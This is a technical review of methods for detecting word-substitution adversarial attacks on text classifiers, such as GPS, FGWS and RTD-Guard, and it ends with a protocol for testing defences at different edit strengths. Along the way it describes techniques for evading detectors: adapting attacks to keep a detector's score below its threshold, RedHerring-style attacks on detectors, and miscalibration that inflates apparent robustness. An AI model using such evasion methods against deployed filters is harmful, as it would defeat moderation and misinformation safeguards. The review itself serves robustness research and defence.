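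In each of the three examples in Yin and colleagues' appendix, the attack changed one word when it stopped as soon as the classifier's answer flipped. The far-boundary versions have two, three and one changed words. In the third example, the video game item, the far-boundary attack changed a different word. Replacing "Game" with "play" gave the wrong category 90% confidence, compared with 57% for replacing "Video" with "tv". Human raters saw little difference in how well the examples kept the original meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary examples from SST-2 averaged 3.96 and far-boundary ones 3.90.

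Heavy edits can also leave a classifier unsure. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows two attacked news items. In one, the attack changed eleven words and left the classifier 63% sure of the wrong category. In the other, it changed two words and left the classifier 72% sure. Testing on far-boundary examples therefore does not replace testing on heavily edited ones.

### Missed attacks that were not mistakes

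In some texts that ADDMU missed, the edit had changed the correct label, so they were not adversarial examples. Yin and colleagues asked online workers to label the sentiment of edited reviews from two ordinary attacks. The table shows how often the workers gave the opposite of the original label.

| Texts and attack | Label changed: caught by ADDMU | Label changed: missed by ADDMU |
|---|---|---|
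| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

In one undetected example, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The classifier labeled the result negative, and high confidence in that label was justified because the new wording is negative.

ADDMU caught 45.9% of BAE's examples on SST-2. Leaving out the texts whose label had changed raises that to about 65%, if the workers saw a representative sample. For TextFooler on the same reviews, the rate rises from 67.1% to about 74%. The correction makes sense if a defender only wants to prevent wrong answers, but not if they want to catch every edited text.

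Yin and colleagues did not report relabelling far-boundary examples in a similar way. Some of the classifier's confident answers on those examples may also be correct. If so, the detection rates in the main table understate how well the detectors protect the classifier.

### Training on confident attacks

Far-boundary examples can also be used as training data. Yin and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier on SST-2 with one kind of adversarial example at a time, then attacked it again with TextFooler.

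| Training data | Success: stops at the flip | Success: runs on |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 94.3% | 88.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial examples | 87.2% | 82.3% |
| Far-boundary examples | 90.2% | 77.1% |

Each kind of training helped against both attacks but worked best against the attack it used for examples, so a defender can't assume that training on the more confident attacks is enough against the weaker ones. Training on only the quarter of the ordinary examples with low data uncertainty and high model uncertainty lowered the first attack's success rate to 85.1%, slightly better than training on all of them.

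### Newer detectors

Recent detectors still assume that attacked texts lie near the classifier's decision boundary. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) masked important words one at a time and measured how far the classifier's internal vector for the text moved. It moved about 1.9 times as far for adversarial examples as for unedited texts. The ratio was almost the same when they masked random words, suggesting that the whole text had become unstable, not only the replaced words. They trained and tested their detector on standard attacks, with no minimum for the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

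Zhu and colleagues likewise assume that attacks often push a text just past the boundary. Their detector masks the five words that look most out of place and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes sharply. It mostly outperformed RDE on Yoo and colleagues' collection of ordinary attacks. Nobody seems to have retested a detector from 2025 or 2026 on far-boundary examples.

The result for this last detector would be hard to predict. Masking can lower the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer by at most 54 points if it starts at 54%, but by up to 95 points if it starts at 95%. Far-boundary examples might therefore be easier to catch, if masking five words is enough to undo the attack.

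## Detectors that look for the changed words

Other detectors pick out individual words that an attacker may have changed, mask or replace them, and check how the classifier reacts. An attack that changes one word in a long review leaves very little to find. There is much more to find when 40 words change, but a detector that checks only 20 words will miss at least half of them. It isn't obvious which attack is easier to catch. Among the detectors below, only Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS) comes with a test that groups texts by the number of changed words.

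### Swapping rare words for common ones

When an attack program replaces a word with a synonym, the synonym is usually rarer. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured the difference for several attacks on a RoBERTa classifier. When PWWS attacked IMDB reviews, a typical replaced word appeared about 1,000 times in the training reviews and its substitute about 80 times. Much of this gap comes from synonym replacement itself, because the gap was even wider, at about 2,000 against 30, when the researchers swapped random words for random synonyms without trying to fool the classifier.

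Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), tries to reverse the swap. It takes every word that is rarer than a set threshold and collects the word's synonyms from WordNet and its nearest neighbours in a word embedding. If the most common of these is more common than the word itself, FGWS puts it in the text instead. It flags the text if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where X is the text as it arrived, X′ is the version with common words, f(·)_y is the classifier's confidence in the answer y that it gave for X, and γ is a second threshold.

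In one example, the PWWS attack replaced "smart" and "sweet" in a line about a playful romantic comedy with "impertinent" and "odoriferous". RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive with 99.9% confidence to negative with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS detector changed both words back, and the confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1%.

At a false positive rate of roughly 10%, FGWS caught 76.4% of PWWS's attacks on IMDB and 65.6% on SST-2. FGWS can replace any number of words, so it isn't limited to light edits by design. But the genetic attack in these tests could change at most 20% of a text, and PWWS changed few words even though it had no limit, so the results are weak evidence about heavier edits.

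FGWS depends much more on which words the attacker picks, and BAE often picks common ones. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) found that FGWS caught 77.6% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB reviews but only 50.2% of BAE's. On short film reviews, it caught 18.5% of BAE's. An attacker could also avoid rare words on purpose. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much less effective because fewer substitutes were available. Whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeed is an open question.

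### Removing words and watching the answer

Mosca and colleagues built a detector called word-level differential reaction (WDR). It removes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's original answer still leads the next most likely one. In their example, an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a negative film review, and the classifier labeled the result positive. Removing either of the new words put "negative" back in the lead. In the unedited review, "negative" stayed well ahead even without "worst". A small classifier, trained on attacked and unedited texts, uses the sorted list of leads to flag attacked texts.

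WDR removes one word at a time, on the assumption that attackers replace as few words as they can, and it works best when they do. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 5.5, labels reviews negative when they score below zero, and each replaced word lowers the score by one point. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes makes six replacements and leaves the score at −0.5, so undoing any one of them restores the correct label. An attack that continues to 12 replacements leaves the score at −6.5, and undoing one only raises it to −5.5. A detector that reverses many replacements at once, as FGWS does, could still detect this attack.

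RTD-Guard, from Zhu and colleagues, masks several words together and uses a ready-made model to choose them. The model is part of ELECTRA, a language model whose training uses two networks. One fills in about 15% of a text with plausible alternatives, and the other learns to spot which words are replacements. Word-substitution attacks leave similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training:

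1. ELECTRA estimates the probability that each token is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The victim classifier processes the text with and without the masks.
4. RTD-Guard squares the change in confidence in the original answer and flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which means a change of more than 30 percentage points.

This takes two queries to the classifier, while WDR needs one for every word. The table shows the percentage of attacks on a BERT classifier that each of three detectors caught at a 10% false positive rate, first for AG News and then for IMDB. The stricter TextFooler is Morris and colleagues' version, which they built to preserve meaning and grammar.

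| Attack | FGWS | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4 / 84.6 | 96.5 / 97.6 | 97.5 / 98.5 |
| PWWS | 91.0 / 88.2 | 94.2 / 92.5 | 98.1 / 98.1 |
| BAE | 65.0 / 62.1 | 91.4 / 95.9 | 98.1 / 98.0 |
| Stricter TextFooler | 64.1 / 72.6 | 94.1 / 98.2 | 100 / 96.3 |

RTD-Guard does about equally well on AG News and IMDB, even though the five tokens it masks are about 11% of a median AG News item and 3% of a median IMDB review. Masking every changed word doesn't seem necessary either. In the news item with eleven changed words, the five masks covered all or part of only five of them, and the classifier still returned to the right category with 98% confidence. In the item with two changed words, some masks fell on stray punctuation codes and did no harm.

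Masking more tokens could help against heavier edits if it doesn't disturb unedited texts. Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with GradMask, an older detector that masks the words most important to the classifier's answer. GradMask raised more false alarms as the number of masks grew, because the most important words in an unedited review carry the sentiment. RTD-Guard's performance held steady or improved, probably because the words that look most out of place in ordinary text tend to be names and other rare words.

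Attackers can target the detectors themselves. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) edited texts so that detectors flagged them while the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

### Importance and sharpness

A classifier's gradient for a word measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in that word's vector. Attackers with access to the classifier's internals use gradients to choose which words to change, and a defender can use them to guess which words an attacker changed. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to score every word's importance in four ways. A small LSTM network processes each set of scores, and a final layer combines the four results.

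If TextShield flags a text, it replaces the most important words with their most common synonyms and classifies the text again. On IMDB reviews that TextFooler had attacked, this raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5%. On unedited reviews, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 88.3%.

Shen and colleagues also noticed that the most damaging attack was the easiest to detect. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 45.5%, while an improved genetic attack cut it to 66.5%. TextShield's F1 was 95.1 against TextFooler and 89.9 against the genetic attack. They conclude that attacks that fool the classifier more often aren't harder to detect, but this result doesn't show how the number of changed words affects detection.

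The sharpness detector doesn't search for words at all, but it is one of the two methods that GPS has to beat. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, start from the same observation as the detectors in the previous section, that most attacks stop just past the decision boundary. Their detector moves the text's input vectors a short distance in whichever direction most undermines the classifier's answer. The score is

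max ℓ(x, y*) over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where x₀ stands for the original vectors, y* is the classifier's answer, ε is the largest distance allowed, and the loss ℓ is higher when the classifier is less sure of y*. A large score means that a small push is enough to shake the answer.

The detector had an AUC of 98.8 against TextFooler on AG News but only 72.8 against the stricter TextFooler. The stricter version generally changes fewer words, so light edits may be harder to detect. But it also uses closer synonyms, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

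Zheng and colleagues measured an AUC of 67.0 for RDE, the density detector from the previous section, against the stricter TextFooler on AG News, but Zhu and colleagues report 95.4 for the same detector, attack, dataset and type of classifier. One of the two test sets may be unusual, so I would not rely much on either figure.

### How GPS works

GPS combines word importance with masking. Tuck and Verma designed it to measure how unstable a text's internal representation is, without relying on whether the classifier changes its answer. It works as follows:

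1. **Compute a reference vector.** The classifier's last layer produces a vector for each token. GPS averages these into one vector for the whole text, e(T).
2. **Rank the words.** In the best version, a word's importance is the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss at that word, added up over its tokens if the word has several. The loss uses the answer the classifier gave, since a detector doesn't know the correct label.
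3. **Mask the top 20, one at a time.** GPS masks the most important word, computes the text's vector again, restores the word and moves on to the next.
4. **Measure each shift.** The sensitivity of word k is the cosine distance between the two vectors,

   s_k = 1 − cos(e(T), e_k),

   where e_k is the text's vector with word k masked. If masking a word leaves the vector pointing in the same direction, its sensitivity is 0.
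5. **Build a trace.** Each word gets two numbers, its sensitivity and its importance, in the order of the text. Words outside the top 20 get zeros.
6. **Classify the trace.** A small network with about 257,000 parameters reads the trace in both directions and decides whether the text is adversarial.

Tuck and Verma illustrate this with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack changes "awful" to "terrible". In the edited sentence, masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.010 for "film" and 0.012 for "severely". Masking "awful" in the original gives 0.014, so the replacement has about twice the effect of the word it replaced.

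Training the network in step 6 requires labelled examples of attacks, and computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's internals. RTD-Guard needs neither, so it is easier to add to a classifier that another company runs.

### Accuracy against TextShield and sharpness

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with two victim classifiers, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa. They ran three attacks on each of the six combinations of dataset and classifier. For each attack, the table gives the average accuracy over the six, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

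| Attack | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% (75.5–87.0) | 81.0% (73.1–84.6) | 85.1% (78.6–91.0) |
| TextFooler | 89.4% (85.9–91.9) | 86.1% (75.6–91.7) | 87.0% (80.0–91.2) |
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% (89.5–96.8) | 85.4% (77.5–90.2) | 84.9% (77.5–89.5) |

GPS was more accurate than TextShield in 14 of the 18 tests and more accurate than the sharpness detector in 13. Its clearest advantage was against DeepWordBug's typos. The sharpness detector did better than GPS against BERT-Attack on both sets of reviews. The paper's headline figure of more than 85% accuracy is an average, and five of GPS's six results against BERT-Attack were below 85%.

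The comparison with TextShield is less certain because Tuck and Verma could not find the official code and wrote their own version from the paper's description. Their version reached 75.6% and 87.0% accuracy on IMDB reviews attacked by TextFooler, while Shen and colleagues reported an F1 of 96.6 for the original. Part of the difference may be that Tuck and Verma attacked RoBERTa and DeBERTa, while the original tests attacked BERT.

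### Training on one attack and testing on another

A detector trained on examples from one attack program may learn patterns specific to that program. Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack and tested it on another, using Yelp and IMDB reviews. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
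| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

The worst result is GPS's fall from 0.943 to 0.649 when it is trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. If the test set has equal numbers of edited and unedited texts, flagging every text would score 0.667. GPS reaches only 0.844 even when trained on BERT-Attack, so about ten points of the fall come from that attack being harder to detect. The other 20 or so come from training on a different attack.

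Tuck and Verma describe this as transfer from a weaker attack to a stronger one. They consider DeepWordBug the weakest attack because detectors catch it most easily, but it doesn't necessarily make lighter edits. In the published results for AG News, its TextAttack version changed a somewhat larger share of the words than BERT-Attack did, although the victim classifiers differed. DeepWordBug misspells words, while BERT-Attack replaces them, so the fall to 0.649 is evidence about a change of attack type and not about the number of words changed.

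The sharpness detector scored almost the same on both attacks in this comparison, 0.835 and 0.839. It sets a threshold and has no network to train on attack examples, so it has less opportunity to overfit to one attack. But when the researchers moved from Yelp to IMDB reviews, its F1 fell from 0.913 to 0.755, while GPS fell only from 0.883 to 0.878.

### How many of the changed words GPS finds

To compare light and heavy edits, Tuck and Verma grouped attacked texts by the number of changed words and measured recall, the share of those words that were among the top 20 that GPS checks. If an attack changed ten words and eight were in the top 20, recall was 80%.

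They compared the gradient ranking with three others. One follows the classifier's attention weights, which control how information flows between words. Another combines attention with gradients, and the last picks words at random. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the rankings behaved quite differently:

- The gradient ranking found more than 80% of the changed words when the attack had changed one to six. It declined with heavier edits but stayed relatively high.
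- The attention ranking dropped sharply beyond six changed words and fell below 40% for the most heavily edited texts.
- Random choice declined in a similar way to attention.

The pattern was much the same for all three attacks. Tuck and Verma conclude that the number of changed words causes the failure, regardless of the attack, and that this explains why attention-based detectors are less accurate. The test is not enough to establish either conclusion.

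### A list of 20 and texts of different lengths

Part of the decline is built into the measure. A list of 20 words can contain at most 20 of the changed words, so when an attack changes d words, the highest possible recall is

min(1, 20/d).

If an attacker changes 25 words, even a perfect ranking has a recall of at most 80%. That limit drops to 50% with 40 changed words and below 40% with more than 50. Low recall on the heaviest edits may therefore reflect the length of the list as well as the quality of the ranking.

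This limit can't explain a drop that begins at seven changed words, because a list of 20 still has room for all of them. The results for random choice point to another explanation. If GPS picks 20 words at random from a text of N words, each changed word has a 20/N chance of being picked. On average, the list contains 20d/N of the d changed words, and dividing by d gives a recall of

20/N.

Choosing 20 words at random should find 40% of the changed words in a 50-word review and 10% in a 200-word review, whether the attack changed two words or 30. The recall of random choice can fall steadily only if the texts get longer, so the decline suggests that the heavily edited reviews were also longer. This is plausible because an attack usually has to change more words in a long review to change the classifier's label.

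Text length could also explain the differences between datasets. Recall was steadiest on AG News, where the texts are short and similar in length. It was lowest for heavy edits on IMDB, where many reviews run to hundreds of words. Tuck and Verma mention length as a likely reason for these differences, but they don't separate its effect from that of the number of changed words within a dataset.

The following invented figures show how two groups of texts can have very different recall when the ranking is equally good in both.

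| | Light edits | Heavy edits |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 50 | 200 |
| Words changed | 4 | 40 |
| Recall by random choice | 40% | 10% |
| Highest possible recall | 100% | 50% |
| Recall of the ranking | 70% | 30% |

The ranking's recall falls from 70% for the light edits to 30% for the heavy ones, but in both groups it is exactly halfway between the recall of random choice and the highest possible recall. It beats random choice by 30 of a possible 60 points for the light edits and by 20 of a possible 40 for the heavy ones.

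The comparison between rankings is still valid despite these objections. All four rankings used the same texts, so text length and the 20-word limit affected them equally. Gradients are better than attention at finding changed words, including in heavily edited reviews. But the test can't show how much of any ranking's decline comes from the extra edits themselves.

### Finding the words and catching the attack

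Even if recall really did fall, GPS wouldn't necessarily miss more attacks, because a detector only has to decide whether someone edited the text, and finding a few of the changed words may be enough for that.

Suppose a detector checks five random words in a 150-word review. Its average recall is 3.3% whether the attack changed one word or 20. But the chance that it checks at least one changed word is 3.3% if the attack changed one word and about 52% if it changed 20. If finding one changed word were enough to flag the review, the detector would catch far more of the 20-word attacks, even though its average recall is the same for both.

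GPS's own results suggest that it can detect attacks when it finds only a few of the changed words. Tuck and Verma varied the number of masked words from 5 to 50, using BERT-Attack's examples against RoBERTa. Masking five words gave more than 98% of the performance of masking 50. If an attack changes 20 words, five masked words can include at most a quarter of them. If detection depended on finding most of the changed words, masking so few should have reduced performance much more, at least on heavily edited texts.

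Random masking worked surprisingly well in some tests too. With RoBERTa as the victim, on IMDB reviews that DeepWordBug had attacked, GPS was right 93.6% of the time with random words and 95.8% with gradients, even though twenty random words would include only about a tenth of the changed words in a 200-word review. The result fits the earlier finding that masking any word, changed or not, moves an attacked text's vector almost twice as far as an unedited one's. But good ranking matters for other attacks. Against BERT-Attack on IMDB, with DeBERTa as the victim, accuracy was 60.6% with random words and 75.5% with gradients.

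Tuck and Verma also tested whether better rankings lead to more accurate detection. They scored each ranking by how many changed words it placed in the top 20 and how near the top they were, then correlated the scores with detection accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that better ranking always went with better detection, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Tests included | Correlation |
|---|---|
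| AG News | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 0.72 |
| IMDB | 0.26 (not significant) |
| BERT-Attack | 0.66 |
| TextFooler | 0.52 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.10 (not significant) |

Finding the changed words seems to help detection on AG News and Yelp, and against attacks that replace whole words. There is no clear link between the two on IMDB or against DeepWordBug. Even the strong correlations compare whole experiments, each with its own ranking method, attack and classifier, so they don't show that GPS is more likely to miss a text with 30 changed words than one with three.

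Tuck and Verma do not report the share of attacks that GPS catches at each number of changed words, so it is unclear whether GPS does worse on heavy edits or does better because there are more changed words to find.

The answer could also depend on why a text has so many changes. The standard attacks stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, so their heavily edited texts are mostly ones where fewer edits weren't enough. If an attacker instead makes 40 changes where ten would have been enough, masking a single word may barely move the text's vector, and GPS masks only one word at a time.

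## How to test a defence across light and heavy attacks

To find out whether a defence works better against light or heavy attacks, a tester has to vary the number of changed words and keep everything else the same. Most published tests instead report one average over whatever edits the attack programs made, which can hide a serious failure.

Suppose that 80% of the attacked texts in a test set have light edits and 20% have heavy ones. A detector that catches 95% of the light attacks and 50% of the heavy ones scores

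0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

A detector that catches 86% of both light and heavy attacks gets the same score. If attackers notice that heavy edits often get past the first detector, and they reverse the proportions of light and heavy attacks, its score drops to 59% while the second detector's stays at 86%.

| Test design | What a tester can learn | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Run an attack with its default settings | How the defence copes with that program | Whether the amount of editing matters |
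| Sort finished attacks by words changed | Which of these attacks the defence misses | Whether the edits or the texts are the cause |
| Set the edit budget in advance and raise it | How many more texts flip when attackers may change more | How the defence copes with heavy edits, if most attacks stop well below the limit |
| Continue past the first flip | How the defence copes with extra edits and confident mistakes | What attackers would do if they planned a heavy edit from the start |
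| Train at each strength and test at every other | Whether protection carries over | Little, but it takes many runs |

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard with the first design, using four ready-made word-level attacks. They left out typos, which spell-checkers can often filter, and rewritten sentences, which they consider less successful and less faithful to the original meaning. This is reasonable for a detector of replaced words, but it leaves some of the heaviest edits untested.

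### Heavily edited texts are different texts

Sorting finished attacks by how many words they changed takes little work, and Tuck and Verma did it for GPS. But because most attacks stop as soon as the classifier's prediction flips, the heavily edited group consists of reviews for which light edits weren't enough. These reviews may be longer or express a clearer opinion than the others.

In this invented example, an attack flips the classifier's label on 80 reviews after changing two words in each, and on another 20 after changing ten. The table shows the share of these reviews that a detector catches, and the share it would catch if the attack kept going until it had changed ten words in every review.

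| | 2 words changed | 10 words changed |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 reviews that flip after two changes | 90% | 95% |
| The 20 reviews that flip after ten changes | Not yet flipped | 60% |

In the 80 reviews that allow a fair comparison, the extra edits make attacks slightly easier to detect. Sorting the finished attacks into light and heavy makes heavy edits seem much harder to detect, with detection rates of 90% for light attacks and 60% for heavy ones.

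Raina and Gales, in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measure how much texts differ in this respect. They define a text's attackability by the smallest edit that flips the classifier's answer,

δ̂ = min G(x, x̃),

where x̃ ranges over all permitted edits of x that flip the answer. G measures how far the edit moves the numerical vectors of the words or the sentence. It does not count changed words, so the results don't translate directly into edit budgets.

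Texts that were easy for one attack were often harder for another. When Raina and Gales ranked texts by the size of the smallest edit that fooled the classifier, the rankings for TextFooler and BAE had a correlation of 0.03 to 0.17, where 0 means no relationship. Part of the disagreement may come from how the attacks measure the size of an edit, because TextFooler limits the change to both words and sentences, while BAE limits only the change to sentences. On film reviews, each of four attacks fooled between 61% and 85% of correctly classified texts, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%. A tester who calls a text robust because one attack failed will therefore often be wrong.

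Matching texts by difficulty before the attack is also hard. Raina and Gales tried to predict which film reviews TextFooler could flip with a small edit. Using the classifier's confidence gave an F1 of 0.24, and using a small trained network gave 0.46. The network lost its advantage when they switched from TextFooler to BAE.

### Setting the number of changes in advance

Standard software can easily limit the number of changed words. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* includes an example with a maximum of two. But an attack that is allowed ten changes and stops as soon as the classifier's label changes will change only two words in most of the reviews in the example above. The detector would catch 84% of the attacks at the ten-word limit, which is an average over 80 light edits and 20 heavy ones.

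A test of heavy edits needs an attack that makes a set number of changes, say ten, even if the label flips after two. ADDMU already ran attacks past the flip to reach a set level of confidence, and a tester can do the same to reach a set number of changed words. The simplest way is to save each text after one, five and 20 changes, with the classifier's confidence at each point. The tester can then compare the same texts at every level and check whether heavy edits matter when confidence is similar. A separate search for each level is also worthwhile, since an attacker who plans 20 changes from the start may choose different words from one who makes five and then adds 15.

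A language model can also write the texts for each attack level. For *PP3D* (2025), a browser-based defence against manipulative web content, gpt-4.1-mini wrote five versions of each text, ranging from minor letter changes to substantial changes in meaning. Each text appears at every level, which avoids the selection problem. But the kind of edit and the meaning change along with the amount of editing, so any of the three could explain a failure at level five.

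### Training at each strength

The most thorough test is to train one version of the defence at each edit rate and test every version at every rate. Tuck and Verma did this with three attack programs instead of edit rates. The detection rates below are invented to show how to read the resulting table.

| Share of words changed in training | Tested at 2% | Tested at 10% | Tested at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
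| 2% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| 30% | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| Equal mix | 80% | 88% | 92% |

The detector trained on heavy edits catches 95% of heavy attacks and 40% of light ones. Most of that gap comes from training, because the detector trained on light edits catches 85% of the same light attacks. Without this second detector, we couldn't rule out that light attacks are simply harder to detect. Comparisons within a column are the safest, because every detector in it is tested on the same attacked texts.

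The comparison is fair only if all versions train on the same number of texts, edited by the same attack, and have the same false positive rate. For hardened classifiers, the tester also has to rerun the attack on each version, because an edit that changes one version's prediction may not change another's.

### When the attack breaks down

A defence can also score well because it confuses the attack program. Most attacks choose words by watching the classifier's confidence, so they can miss edits that would work if that confidence barely moves. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect on purpose. A classifier computes a raw score l for each category and converts the scores into probabilities. They divided the scores by a temperature T first:

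P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

Changing the temperature T does not change which category has the highest probability, so the classifier labels every text as it did before. Suppose the correct label leads by 3 points and replacing one word cuts the lead to 2. With T at 1, confidence falls from 95% to 88%, and the attack program can use that drop to identify the word as important. With T at 0.1, the leads become 30 and 20, and both confidences round to 1 at eight decimal places.

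The table shows the accuracy under attack of a DeBERTa classifier of short film reviews. The last column uses the remedy described below it.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Overconfident copy | Overconfident copy, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

The remedy is to calibrate the classifier before attacking it. The tester uses labelled texts to find the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit the correct labels, attacks a copy set to that temperature, and then gives the resulting texts to the original classifier. For an underconfident classifier, calibration did not reveal the full effect of the attack. DeepWordBug reduced its accuracy to 31.5% after calibration, but to 22.0% when Raina and colleagues instead searched for the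 temperature that made attacks most successful.

The problem can also arise by accident. DDi-AT, a published adversarial training method, seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy fell to 18.4% after calibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales gradients during training. Real improvements remain after calibration. Training at a very high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% when both classifiers were calibrated before the attack.

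If the attack program can't identify which words affect the classifier's output, it may also inflate the edit counts by changing unimportant ones. The classifier will then seem to require heavier attacks than it does.

### Scores that favour light edits

Some researchers avoid edit budgets and combine an attack's success and its similarity to the original in one score. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, did this in BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. They argue that nobody can say in general how many words of a news article can change before its credibility changes. Each edited text instead gets the score

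confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer flips and 0 otherwise. A language model called BLEURT estimates semantic similarity. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance in characters to the length of the longer text. An attack's final score is the average over all texts.

The table shows results for sentences that may contain propaganda, averaged over four classifiers. SCPN is a program that paraphrases the whole text.

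| Attack | Answers flipped | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DeepWordBug | 26% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| SCPN | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

SCPN fooled the classifiers about twice as often as DeepWordBug but got about half the score. The lower score is partly fair, because SCPN's paraphrases often lost the meaning. On whole news articles, SCPN flipped 82% of the answers and scored 0.00, with a character similarity of 0.02. Even unrelated English texts of equal length are normally more similar than that, so SCPN probably returned only a fragment of each article.

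But the formula would also penalise a good paraphrase. A successful rewrite with a semantic similarity of 0.9 and a character similarity of 0.4 would score 0.36, while a successful typo with similarities of 0.95 and 0.98 would score 0.93. A typo attack that succeeds on 39% of texts would therefore match a rewriting attack that succeeds on all of them. A propagandist who only needs the message to get through would prefer the rewriting attack.

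Using the BODEGA score in competitions further rewards light edits. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one team's attempt to maximise the score in such a competition.

A high score does not guarantee a valid edit either. Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 of the highest-scoring BERT-Attack examples, 20 from each of four tasks, and judged that 14 had changed the meaning too much. Eight of these were rumours and five were fact-checking examples, including one that changed a film's date from 1986 to 1987. The researchers also report success, similarity and queries separately, which is more useful for testing a defence than the combined score.

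### What existing data allow

For *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022) ran 12 attack programs against three kinds of classifier on six datasets of opinions and abusive comments, and collected 1,539,881 successful attacks. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes the released version, which has 1,504,607 attacks.

The public files of *TCAB* (2022) contain about 1.2 million of these attacks. For each one, they list the share of words changed, the number of queries, the classifier's probabilities before and after, and an identifier for the original text. A tester can therefore separate all three meanings of "strong" and compare light and heavy edits of the same text. According to REACT-NLP's *DataSheet*, all versions of a text are in the same data split, so a detector can't do well by recognising texts it was trained on.

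However, the collection leaves out failed attacks, and the tester can't infer them from missing entries. On SST-2 film reviews, TextFooler succeeded 5,500 times at a 94% success rate, which implies about 5,900 attempts. DeepWordBug succeeded 74,100 times at a 79% rate, which implies about 94,000. So if a review has no TextFooler version, most likely nobody ran TextFooler on it.

The amount of editing also varies with the toolkit. The four attacks from OpenAttack changed a larger share of words than any of the eight from TextAttack, so a detector that learned quirks of OpenAttack could seem good at catching heavy edits. The limit of 500 queries per text is another problem, because some attacks probably ran out of queries on long texts before they could make enough changes.

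Many of the edited texts also no longer fit their original label. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 edited texts. About 81% of the abusive comments kept their original label, but only about half of the opinion texts did. The abuse data are therefore better for testing whether a defence prevents wrong answers.

Xie and colleagues trained detectors on all but one of the attacks and tested them on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 82% for a simple linear detector and 86% for one built from decision trees. Leaving out a range of edit rates instead of an attack would be an easy way to start filling in the train-by-test table, as long as the tester compares edits from the same program.

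### A worked protocol

Suppose that a website wants to test a toxic-comment filter and the attack detector that it runs alongside it.

1. Choose toxic comments that the filter labels correctly, 400 of about 50 words and 400 of about 200 words. Keep all versions of a comment together when dividing the data into training and test sets.

2. Set budgets by both count and rate:

   | Length | 1 word | 5 words | 20 words |
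   |---|---|---|---|
   | 50 words | 2% | 10% | 40% |
   | 200 words | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

A tester can compare short and long comments at the same edit rate by changing five words in a 50-word comment and 20 in a 200-word one, which is 10% of each. Changing five words in both compares them at the same edit count. To measure the effect of more edits separately from the effect of length, the tester can vary the number of edits among comments of the same length.

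3. Run several attacks at each budget, once with a stop at the first flip and once with exactly the set number of changes. Include misspellings, synonyms and added words. Test rewrites by a language model too, and group them by edit distance. Record the failures, the number of queries and the filter's confidence.

4. Calibrate the filter, then adapt the attacks to the defence. The search should look for edits that flip the filter's answer and also keep the detector's score below its threshold. Raise the query limit until further queries stop helping, and then try a different search method in case the first one is stuck.

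5. Choose the detector's threshold with separate unedited comments and keep it for every budget. With 10,000 comments, a 1% false positive rate means about 100 false alarms, which is enough for a fairly stable estimate. Check the rate for short and long comments separately.

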